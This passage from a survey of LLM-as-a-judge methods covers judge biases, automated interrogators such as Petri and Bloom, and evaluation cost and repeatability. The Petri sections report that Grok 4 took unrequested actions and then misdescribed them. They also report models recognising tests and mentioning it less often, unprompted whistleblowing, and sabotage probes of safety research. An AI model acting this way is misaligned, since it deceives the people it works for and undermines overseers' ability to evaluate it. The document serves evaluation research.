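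The direction of the bias can change between tasks, even for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model chose the second summary in both orders for 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 794 of 908 such pairs and chose the first summary in both orders for only one. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

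Judging each pair of answers in both orders is safer because it works whichever position the judge favours. However, it doubles the number of judgements, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie, even if the judge had a real preference that was weaker than its position bias. The remaining error is mostly noise. If the evaluator forgets to swap the answers and one system always comes first, though, position bias skews the comparison.

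### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length is a plausible sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues report that the people in their data had similar biases. A judge errs when it rewards length that adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by taking 23 answers that contained numbered lists and putting a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

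Judges' bias toward longer answers may have become much smaller. For all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length. These correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.02, so some of the 21 should have been larger even if length had no effect. A correlation near zero could also hide a preference for length if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse. Padding the same answer, as in the older test, avoids this ambiguity. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

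### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for answer length, which had a large effect on win rates. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline model, to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts, where *m* is the evaluated system, *b* the baseline and *x* the instruction:

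P(m beats b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number *z* into a probability. The first term compares the two systems, and alone is the Bradley–Terry model with θ as the logarithm of a system's strength. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from additional length. The third term accounts for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline.

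After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a system has θₘ − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the third term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, which gives a total of 0.21 and a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%.

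Changes of this kind happened on the real leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Snorkel's tuned Mistral model, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which put it behind Claude. The range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores between concise and detailed answers narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

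The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. The formula also doesn't distinguish padding from detail that the user needed, so when a system wins because its longer answers cover something the baseline left out, the correction may remove some of the credit it deserves. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

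### Style over substance

Headings, lists and a confident tone can make an answer look better than it is. A judge can easily notice these, but checking a claim requires knowledge or calculation.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained an early LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations, and GPT-4's average score for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that a little training can quickly teach a model the style that GPT-4 prefers. But the original model had not been trained to answer requests, and learning to do so makes a model more useful, so the two scores don't show how much of the gain was style.

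Arena-Hard's style control adjusts for length and Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold type. Like AlpacaEval's length adjustment, it adds a term for each feature to the regression, then compares the systems as if they didn't differ in those features. Scale AI also adjusts its human votes for length and formatting, since these can sway people too. The method works only for features that a program can count, and a confident tone is harder to count than bullet points. It may also count a list against a system when a list really is the clearest way to answer.

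### The judge's own answers and those of related models

A judge may favour its own answers, or those of models from the same family. This is hard to measure because those answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to conclude that either was biased.

Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for other families can misstate its bias, because some families give better answers. In their experiment, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points relative to the other judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about 50%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. But the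 Qwen judge gave other families' answers an average of 46%, and the Yi judge gave them about 50%. Comparing each judge's scores across families therefore exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias and hid the Yi judge's, because Qwen's answers were better than Yi's.

By this measure, judges from all four families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. No judge rated its own output, so the bias was towards related models. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on the same answers, although the two human judges agreed only two thirds of the time. For comparison, the median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.1 points in May 2026. The two numbers measure different things, but a bias of this size could easily decide a close contest between models.

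Familiarity is a possible cause of the family effect. The judge gave each word or part of a word in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave those in another family's answer. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, because something else could make a text both predictable and highly rated. To test whether familiarity is the cause, researchers would have to vary how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

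Other experiments found that some judges do not favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after allowing for quality, but that Llama 3 8B marked its own down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. Evaluators therefore need to measure the bias for each judge and task. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers.

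Hiding the names of the models does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names changed this bias by only about 8%. It is more reliable to choose judges that aren't related to any of the systems, or a panel in which every model family has equal weight. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the two answers in each comparison came from the same model with different settings, so a preference for that model's writing couldn't favour either side.

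A judge's bias toward its own answers doesn't always change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three judges. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. All three judges put the models in the same order because the differences between the models were large enough.

### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten LLM judges were wrong about the same cases and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

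n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges helps little, because even a thousand with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The leading models, including those from different companies, shared even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying design. A panel of the best individual judges may therefore perform less well than their individual accuracy suggests.

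Similar training is a likely reason that LLM judges make the same errors, but not the only one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper and faster kind of model for scoring against rubrics, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible explanations, including that the judges read the criteria too literally and that human raters followed conventions the rubric didn't state. A clearer rubric might fix either problem, but using another model wouldn't necessarily do so.

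If the judges' shared errors are unrelated to which system wrote the answer, they only make the ranking less certain than the panel's agreement suggests. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges as independent. However, if all the judges overrate long answers, they will agree on the wrong winner, and a correct margin of error won't reveal the mistake. Voting methods also differ in how well they handle errors shared by most of the panel and errors made by only a few judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted verdicts to choose the voting method before using the panel on new answers.

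## Automated interrogators that conduct the conversation

A judge that reads a finished conversation is limited to the questions the interrogator asked. If a witness mentions a sister and the interrogator never brings her up again, the judge can't find out whether the witness would later contradict itself about her. An interrogator can ask about the sister again twenty messages later, press for details when an answer is vague, or mention a film that doesn't exist to see whether the witness claims to have watched it. Researchers now also use language models as interrogators, and these models generate each message based on the replies so far.

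### Why asking questions helps

Total variation distance, which measures how much a machine's replies differ from people's, also shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Let TV(x) be the distance for replies to a message x, and let q(x) be the probability that x comes up in the conversations that the judge reads. If each reply is equally likely to come from a person or the machine, the best possible accuracies are

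reading one exchange: ½ + ½ Σ q(x) TV(x)

choosing the message: ½ + ½ max TV(x)

The accuracy a judge can reach by reading ordinary exchanges depends on the average distance between the machine's replies and people's, while the accuracy an interrogator can reach by choosing its messages depends on the largest distance for any message. Suppose a machine answers 99 out of 100 ordinary messages exactly as people do, but answers the hundredth in a way that no person would. A judge that reads one random exchange can be right at most 50.5% of the time. An interrogator that sends the hundredth message can be right every time, but it has to know which message that is.

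Groß, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalizing GANs*, tested interactive judging outside conversation. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a program that produces artificial examples against a discriminator, which normally has no influence over the examples it receives. They made the discriminator an interrogator by letting it act on the source of the data. In one case study, a computer inferred an agent's behaviour while controlling the agent's surroundings. In the other, a robot inferred how its own sensors were arranged while controlling its movements. A robot that never approaches an obstacle can learn little about which way its sensors point. Both case studies produced more accurate models when the discriminator could interact. *Turing learning* (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which classifiers also controlled what an agent responded to.

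*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical version of the Turing test in which the interrogator, the imitator and the agent being imitated can all be arbitrary interactive programs. In one variant, the imitator can practise on a copy of the agent before the test begins.

The automated interrogators that AI developers use today mostly look for harmful or dishonest behaviour instead of trying to tell humans from machines.

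### How Petri conducts a test

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a freely available tool in which one language model questions another and a third scores the conversation. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. When version 3.0 came out in May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted people outside the company to see the results as neutral.

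Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the current version with a scenario about mania:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test. This one tells the interrogator, which Petri's developers call the auditor, to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it. The aim is to see whether the evaluated system will support the user's destructive plans.
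2. The interrogator plans the scenario and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It then sends a first message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night.
3. The evaluated system replies. It sees the system prompt and the conversation, but not the seed instruction or the interrogator's plans.
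4. The interrogator reads the reply and writes the next message. Some scenarios also give the evaluated system tools, such as a way to open files. The interrogator then invents what the tool returns, and no real program runs.
5. The conversation continues until the interrogator ends it or reaches a limit, which is 30 turns by default. The judge then reads the transcript.

The interrogator can also *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. Only the interrogator keeps a record of the abandoned branch. If the evaluated system urges the user to talk to someone before leaving for Nevada, the interrogator can go back, leave out any mention of the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Rolling back wouldn't work on a human witness, who would remember the first attempt.

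Rolling back the conversation makes it possible to compare responses to different wordings. However, a request that doesn't mention the savings is missing one of the warning signs, so a system that helps with the road trip hasn't necessarily become less cautious.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of finding a failure. If a system misbehaves in 10% of attempts, five independent attempts have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing at least one failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three results when it uses Petri: whether a behaviour occurred in the last branch, whether it occurred in any branch, and the share of branches in which it occurred. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

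Petri's judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a list of qualities, such as flattering the user unprompted. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 of these. The judge must cite numbered messages to justify each score. Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details when it picked out quotations before writing its assessment. Some of the scores concern the test itself, including how plausible the scenario was and whether the interrogator carried it out properly. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before relying on the others.

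### What Petri found

Anthropic has published two broad comparisons of models. The second comes from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 111 | 181 |
| Models used as interrogators | 5 | 2 |
| Models used as judges | 5 | 3 |
| Transcripts per evaluated system | 555 | 362 |
| Best results overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
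| Most notable for deceiving users | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 | Grok 4 |

In the second comparison, Grok 4 often took an action nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when questioned. A single request would not have revealed the deception, which came in reply to a follow-up question.

The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little in isolation. Many seed instructions aren't designed to bring out the behaviour that a given score measures, so adding or removing seeds would change a model's average even if the model stayed the same. The comparisons also aren't neutral. In January 2026, both interrogators and two of the three judges came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose models did best, and Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and an evaluated system. In the first comparison, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other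 judges did.

Petri also let Anthropic vary one detail of a scenario at a time. In tests about whistleblowing, the evaluated system worked inside an invented company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Models were more likely to report it to outsiders when the company's leaders were implicated and when the models had been told to act on their own. But some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though its documents said this was safe. Anthropic suggests that these models were playing a part in what looked like a story about a cover-up, in which case the tests partly measured how models respond to fiction.

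### Checking the verdicts against human readers

In its first announcement of Petri, Anthropic advises users to read a sample of transcripts themselves but gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with human readers. Other projects that use automated interrogators have published checks of how well their judges agree with humans, all of them small.

Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research when given the chance. Their LLM judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but human reviewers found that every flagged transcript they reread was a false alarm. This left no confirmed case of sabotage. Without human review, the false alarms would have been counted as sabotage. However, rereading flagged transcripts can't show how much sabotage the judge missed.

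In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person judged ten cases from each of three automated judges without seeing their verdicts. One judge looked for models that changed files when the user had only asked a question, and the person agreed with it in seven of the ten cases. The researchers attributed the disagreement to the person, who had ignored edits that seemed unimportant even though the written criteria counted every edit. That is a fair reading of the criteria, but it also shows that a judge can apply a rule exactly and still give a verdict that a sensible reader would reject. The researchers intended the check only to catch serious faults, since ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

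The most encouraging figure is a correlation of 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1's scores and human scores, reported for a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a correlation of 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human readers most consistently on transcripts with very high or very low scores. Gupta and colleagues note that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models.

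### How Bloom differs

Petri looks for the kinds of behaviour a model might show, while Bloom measures how often one behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model decides what counts as an example and invents many scenarios that might bring it out. An interrogator then conducts each conversation, and a judge scores it. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom originally had no rollback, so the interrogator couldn't keep returning to the same point in a conversation to try again until an attempt worked. Since version 3.0 of Petri, Bloom has used Petri's interrogator to run its scenarios.

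To test whether Bloom could detect known behaviours, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming steadily more peppy, and hid these instructions from the interrogator and the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the altered models from the originals. It failed only on self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that the method can detect obvious quirks, though a model that hid its behaviour would be a harder test.

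### Simulated users

An interrogator that tests an assistant usually has to play an ordinary user, and the result is informative only if real users behave similarly. Early simulated users followed rules and worked through a list of goals. The simplest method today is to prompt a language model with a character, some background and a goal.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, found that users simulated by prompting a language model were too agreeable. They compared these simulated users with real users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Conversations with the simulated users contained far fewer chatbot failures than conversations with real users. If simulated users are never resistant or distressed, testing with them won't reveal that a chatbot handles such people badly.

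The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on up to 160,000 real sessions to write the user's side of the conversation. Its simulated users then exposed about as many failures as real ones, but they used repetitive phrases. To fix this, the researchers trained the simulator against a discriminator that estimates, after each user message, the probability *p* that the user is real. The reward for a message is the change it makes to the log-odds:

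reward = log(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − log(p_before / (1 − p_before))

A message that raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.59 gets a reward of about 0.4, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 gets 2.4. Both add nine percentage points, but the second increase is harder to achieve because *p* is already high. A message that makes the user look less real gets a negative reward.

In each round, Zhu and colleagues took the two lowest-scoring messages from a simulated session and generated eight alternatives to each. They kept a pair of messages only if the better one had a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward, and trained the simulator to prefer the better one. They then trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator's sessions for the next round. Each discriminator only had to detect the latest version of the simulator, because the goal was to make the simulator realistic. Gao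 and colleagues had trained their discriminator on every earlier attacker because they wanted a robust judge.

After three rounds, people who worked with the simulators were shown pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and said which was real. The researchers also had 14 chatbots talk to the simulated users and compared each chatbot's failure rate with its rate among real users.

| Simulated users | People who picked the real session | Correlation with real failure rates |
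|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o | – | 0.48 |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | – | 0.63 |
| Trained on real sessions | 67% | 0.53 |
| After one round against a discriminator | 64% | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 56% | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 55% | 0.78 |

With 100 pairs per simulator, 55% and 56% are consistent with guessing. A discriminator could still detect the simulated users, but after ten turns the correlation between its predictions and the truth was 0.34, down from 0.80 before the adversarial rounds. People overlooked differences that a program could learn, as they had with GPT-5's written answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

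For an evaluator, the last column matters more than whether people can spot the simulation. A correlation of 0.82 suggests that simulated users can help pick the better of two chatbots before release. But with only 14 chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94, so the table doesn't firmly establish which simulator is best. GPT-5 identified the failures in both the real and the simulated sessions, so if it consistently misjudged a particular chatbot, the same mistake would appear in both failure rates and make them look more alike. Few developers have 160,000 recorded sessions to train on.

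Agreeable simulated users can also inflate scores. Zhu and colleagues tried their method on MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations about practical tasks. After they made the simulated user more realistic over three rounds, the chatbot's success rate fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. The software counted a task as successful if the simulated user treated it as finished, without checking whether the chatbot's information was right. The lower figure may therefore be more accurate, although the researchers had no real users to confirm it with.

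Petri's simulated users are prompted rather than trained on real sessions, and their messages differ noticeably from human ones. Anthropic tells the interrogator to write in lower case with uneven spelling and punctuation. In a comparison with a large collection of human chats, the interrogator still used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

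### Leading questions and missing scenarios

An interrogator can cause the behaviour it is supposed to detect. In Anthropic's whistleblowing tests, the evaluated system sometimes reported its concerns to the user and waited for instructions. The interrogator then asked something like "Are there any authorities that should know?" A system that contacts the authorities after such a hint is following a suggestion rather than deciding on its own. Early versions of Petri's interrogator also either badgered systems into misbehaving or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic improved the balance by rewriting the instructions, but says it is still imperfect.

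Souly and colleagues ran into the same problem when they told the interrogator to look for misalignment. It sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training a model to do pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Some evaluated systems refused, which made them seem unwilling to help with ordinary research. The researchers then removed the instruction to look for misalignment from those tests. Telling an interrogator what to look for can make it more reliable, but it also encourages it to distort the test to get that result.

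The opposite error is to miss a behaviour because the interrogator never creates the situation that would bring it out. Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so Petri relies on people to write the seed instructions. A model can produce variations on a seed, but these tend to explore the same idea. Even hundreds of transcripts can miss a rare behaviour. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations of the kind being tested, there is a 96% chance that 362 transcripts will contain no example.

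The choice of interrogator also affects which behaviours are detected. When Gupta and colleagues had different models conduct the same Bloom scenarios, most of them brought out the increasingly peppy behaviour strongly, with a gap of about six points between the altered model and the original. With GPT-5 the gap was only one point, so someone using it alone might have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal. But GPT-5 was better than Claude Opus 4.1 at simulating complicated technical settings. Some interrogators also make basic mistakes, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which confused itself with the evaluated system in about 10% of transcripts when used in Petri.

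### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave better in a conversation that shows signs of being a test than it would with a real user. Petri's early scenarios contained many such signs, including tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents" and messages dated 2024, which a model trained on later material could recognise as out of date.

Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The evaluated system played a research assistant inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was slightly more accurate when the researchers asked both models directly whether a conversation came from a test, so it apparently recognised tests at least as well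 as Sonnet but mentioned them less often.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model detects a test, since it may do so without saying so. Rollback also lets the interrogator go back whenever the evaluated system mentions a test and try again until the system doesn't mention one. The final branch then contains no mention of testing, but perhaps only because the interrogator found a wording that didn't prompt one.

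The institute's researchers also built a more realistic setting by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They compared the simulated sessions with real ones recorded at the institute. On ordinary programming tasks, even the best model could pick out the simulated session only 62% of the time. But in the sabotage scenarios, all the models could still tell that the simulated sessions were more likely to be tests.

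The difference arises because some clues come from the setting and others from the task. Better tools and more believable users can remove clues from the setting. Clues from the task are harder to remove, because a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to give it a chance to do so, and few real users do. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if models will face the same tasks in real use, since they would have the same suspicion there.

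Anthropic made two changes in Petri 2.0 to reduce clues in the setting that a conversation is a test. It rewrote the seed instructions to include more concrete background and make temptations less obvious. It also added a *realism filter*, a language model that checks each of the interrogator's messages before the evaluated system sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Among Claude models, the new seeds alone cut mentions of testing by a median of 21.7%, the filter alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% cut would take a system from mentioning testing in 30% of conversations to about 16%.

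The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most of the evaluated systems. It should have risen if awareness of being tested had been holding back bad behaviour and the changes had reduced that awareness. Recognising a test may make little difference to how these models behave, or they may still have recognised the tests but mentioned them less often. Anthropic has no firm evidence about how much the changes reduced unspoken recognition.

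The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought it was more likely that some models had overlooked the temptations, which now came later and among routine material, than that their behavior had improved. When a model misses an opportunity to misbehave, the test doesn't show what it would have done if it had noticed.

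In version 3.0, the filter is off by default. When it is on, the model that writes the messages also rates their realism by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. That model may overlook its own habits, but users can choose a different one for the check. Anthropic has also released an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use. This leaves the interrogator with less to invent, but the task itself can still reveal that it is a test.

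## Cost and repeatability gained by automation

Tools such as Petri can produce hundreds of scored conversations with little human work, whereas Jones and Bergen's longer games took 198 hours of people's time. Even before LLM judges, researchers often replaced the human judge with a classifier to save time and money, according to Gao and colleagues (2021), who trained their own classifier in about 48 hours on one graphics processor. An LLM judge doesn't need that training, so its users pay only for the text it reads and writes.

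### The price of a verdict

Companies that host language models charge by the token. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices for 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o-mini to $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a request and two answers come to 2,000 tokens, reading them costs between 0.03 cents and 1 cent. Output costs extra, which matters if the judge reasons at length.

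In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), some 60,000 verdicts from five judges cost about $157, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), pilot runs with 3,700 calls to a judge cost about $33, or 0.9 cents per call. Some of those calls produced no verdict because the response hit the length limit first.

The cost of a human verdict depends on the annotator's reading time and hourly pay. If an annotator takes three minutes per comparison and earns $20 an hour, each verdict costs $1. Based on the two experiments' prices, the costs for 1,000 comparisons would then be as follows.

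| | Verdicts | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators per comparison | 3,000 | 150 | $3,000 |
| One LLM judge, both answer orders | 2,000 | – | $5–18 |
| The same judge, run five times | 10,000 | – | $26–89 |
| Three annotators on 200 of the comparisons, to check the judge | 600 | 30 | $600 |

A single run of the judge costs less than 1% as much as the annotators. Even if we assume a reading time of only one minute and pay of $10 an hour, the annotators would cost $500, more than 25 times the higher estimate for the judge.

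But the cost of a single run leaves out two expenses. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and researchers have to check the judge's verdicts against human labels. Including both raises the automated total to $626–689 and reduces the saving from over 99% to just under 80%. Nearly all of that total is human labour. Researchers can reuse the labels, so evaluating a second system adds only $26–89, provided they keep the same judge and the new system's answers resemble the ones they used to check it. Statistical corrections can also reduce the number of labels needed. The table leaves out the time spent writing and testing the instructions, which human annotators also need.

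Automation saves even more time than money. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, GPT-4.1 completed 17,000 judgements in one day. One annotator spending three minutes on each would need 850 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

### The same judge and the same answers

Of the three meanings of objectivity, repeatability should be the easiest for a program to achieve. At temperature zero a language model always takes the most probable token, so a judge should return the same verdict every time, but hosted models often don't. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how companies run them. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order may depend on which other customers' requests a server is processing. Ayyagari did not test this explanation, but it fits a 2024 experiment cited in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, in which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty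 ran openly available judges locally and found no variation at temperature zero.

Ayyagari had four hosted judges compare ten models with a fixed baseline, running each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate on AlpacaEval was 9.7%. The disagreements were concentrated in the difficult comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, but on the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

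*Behind Aggregate Scores* found a much higher rate of change between runs. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 requests, and rerunning it at temperature zero changed 21.2% of the outcomes. The two models were almost equally good, so many comparisons were close. Each outcome also combined two judgements, one for each order of the answers, so it had two chances to change. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of requests.

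Much of this noise cancels out in the overall score. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three identical runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes changed in its favour and 49 against it. Its rank among the 28 models on the leaderboard was less stable, at 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of one another.

Ayyagari's judges also varied in how stable their rankings were. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in every run, while Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku, which almost never changed a verdict, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. More runs would not settle the order of most neighbouring models, because even with a perfectly repeatable judge, Arena-Hard's 500 requests would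 be too few to separate five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking. For ranking systems, money is therefore usually better spent on more requests than on more runs. Repeated runs matter more when someone relies on individual verdicts, for example to flag unsafe replies.

Raising a model's temperature adds randomness to its verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reported 86% at temperature one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low consistency even with identical prompts and settings, although newer and larger models did better.

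Some recent models, including three of Han and Kim's five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), don't let users set the temperature. Those three each gave the same verdict three times in a row in 81% to 87% of comparisons. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran at temperature zero and did so in 94% and 100%, respectively.

### Changes to the prompt and the model

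*Behind Aggregate Scores* also tested how much the judge's instructions matter, using the same 500 pairs of answers throughout. The table compares three changes with an ordinary rerun.

| Change to the instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the original | Outcomes that change when the new version is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
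| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

Most of the differences in the second and third rows would have occurred on a rerun with unchanged instructions. Subtracting the average rerun rate of the old and new instructions leaves 3.8 percentage points for the coding description and 6.7 for the accuracy criterion. Removing the reasoning accounts for 28.2 points, although that version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors.

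The version without reasoning was by far the most repeatable, but it declared a tie on 43.5% of requests, up from 18.5%. A judge can therefore become more repeatable by telling fewer answers apart.

Changing the model can be more disruptive than changing the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three openly available judges with their successors and had each version score the same proposals for machine-learning research. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this change would have occurred between two runs of the same version, since the temperature was 0.6.

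The new Mistral model gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, though it wrote different comments about each one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not occur when the model reviewed code. The percentages may not carry over to chatbots, since research proposals aren't conversations. But the result shows why adjusting a new judge's average score to match the old one's is not enough, because that adjustment can't restore the order of two items that have swapped places or separate items that now have the same score.

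Zhang and Yang knew when the model changed, but Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without telling users. Norman and colleagues did not measure the effect of these updates, and the best available evidence comes from an announced one. In Ayyagari's experiment, changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard. Users can often request a fixed version, but only for as long as the company offers it. Ayyagari also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn during the study. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an openly available model and keeping a copy.

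### Replacing the judge

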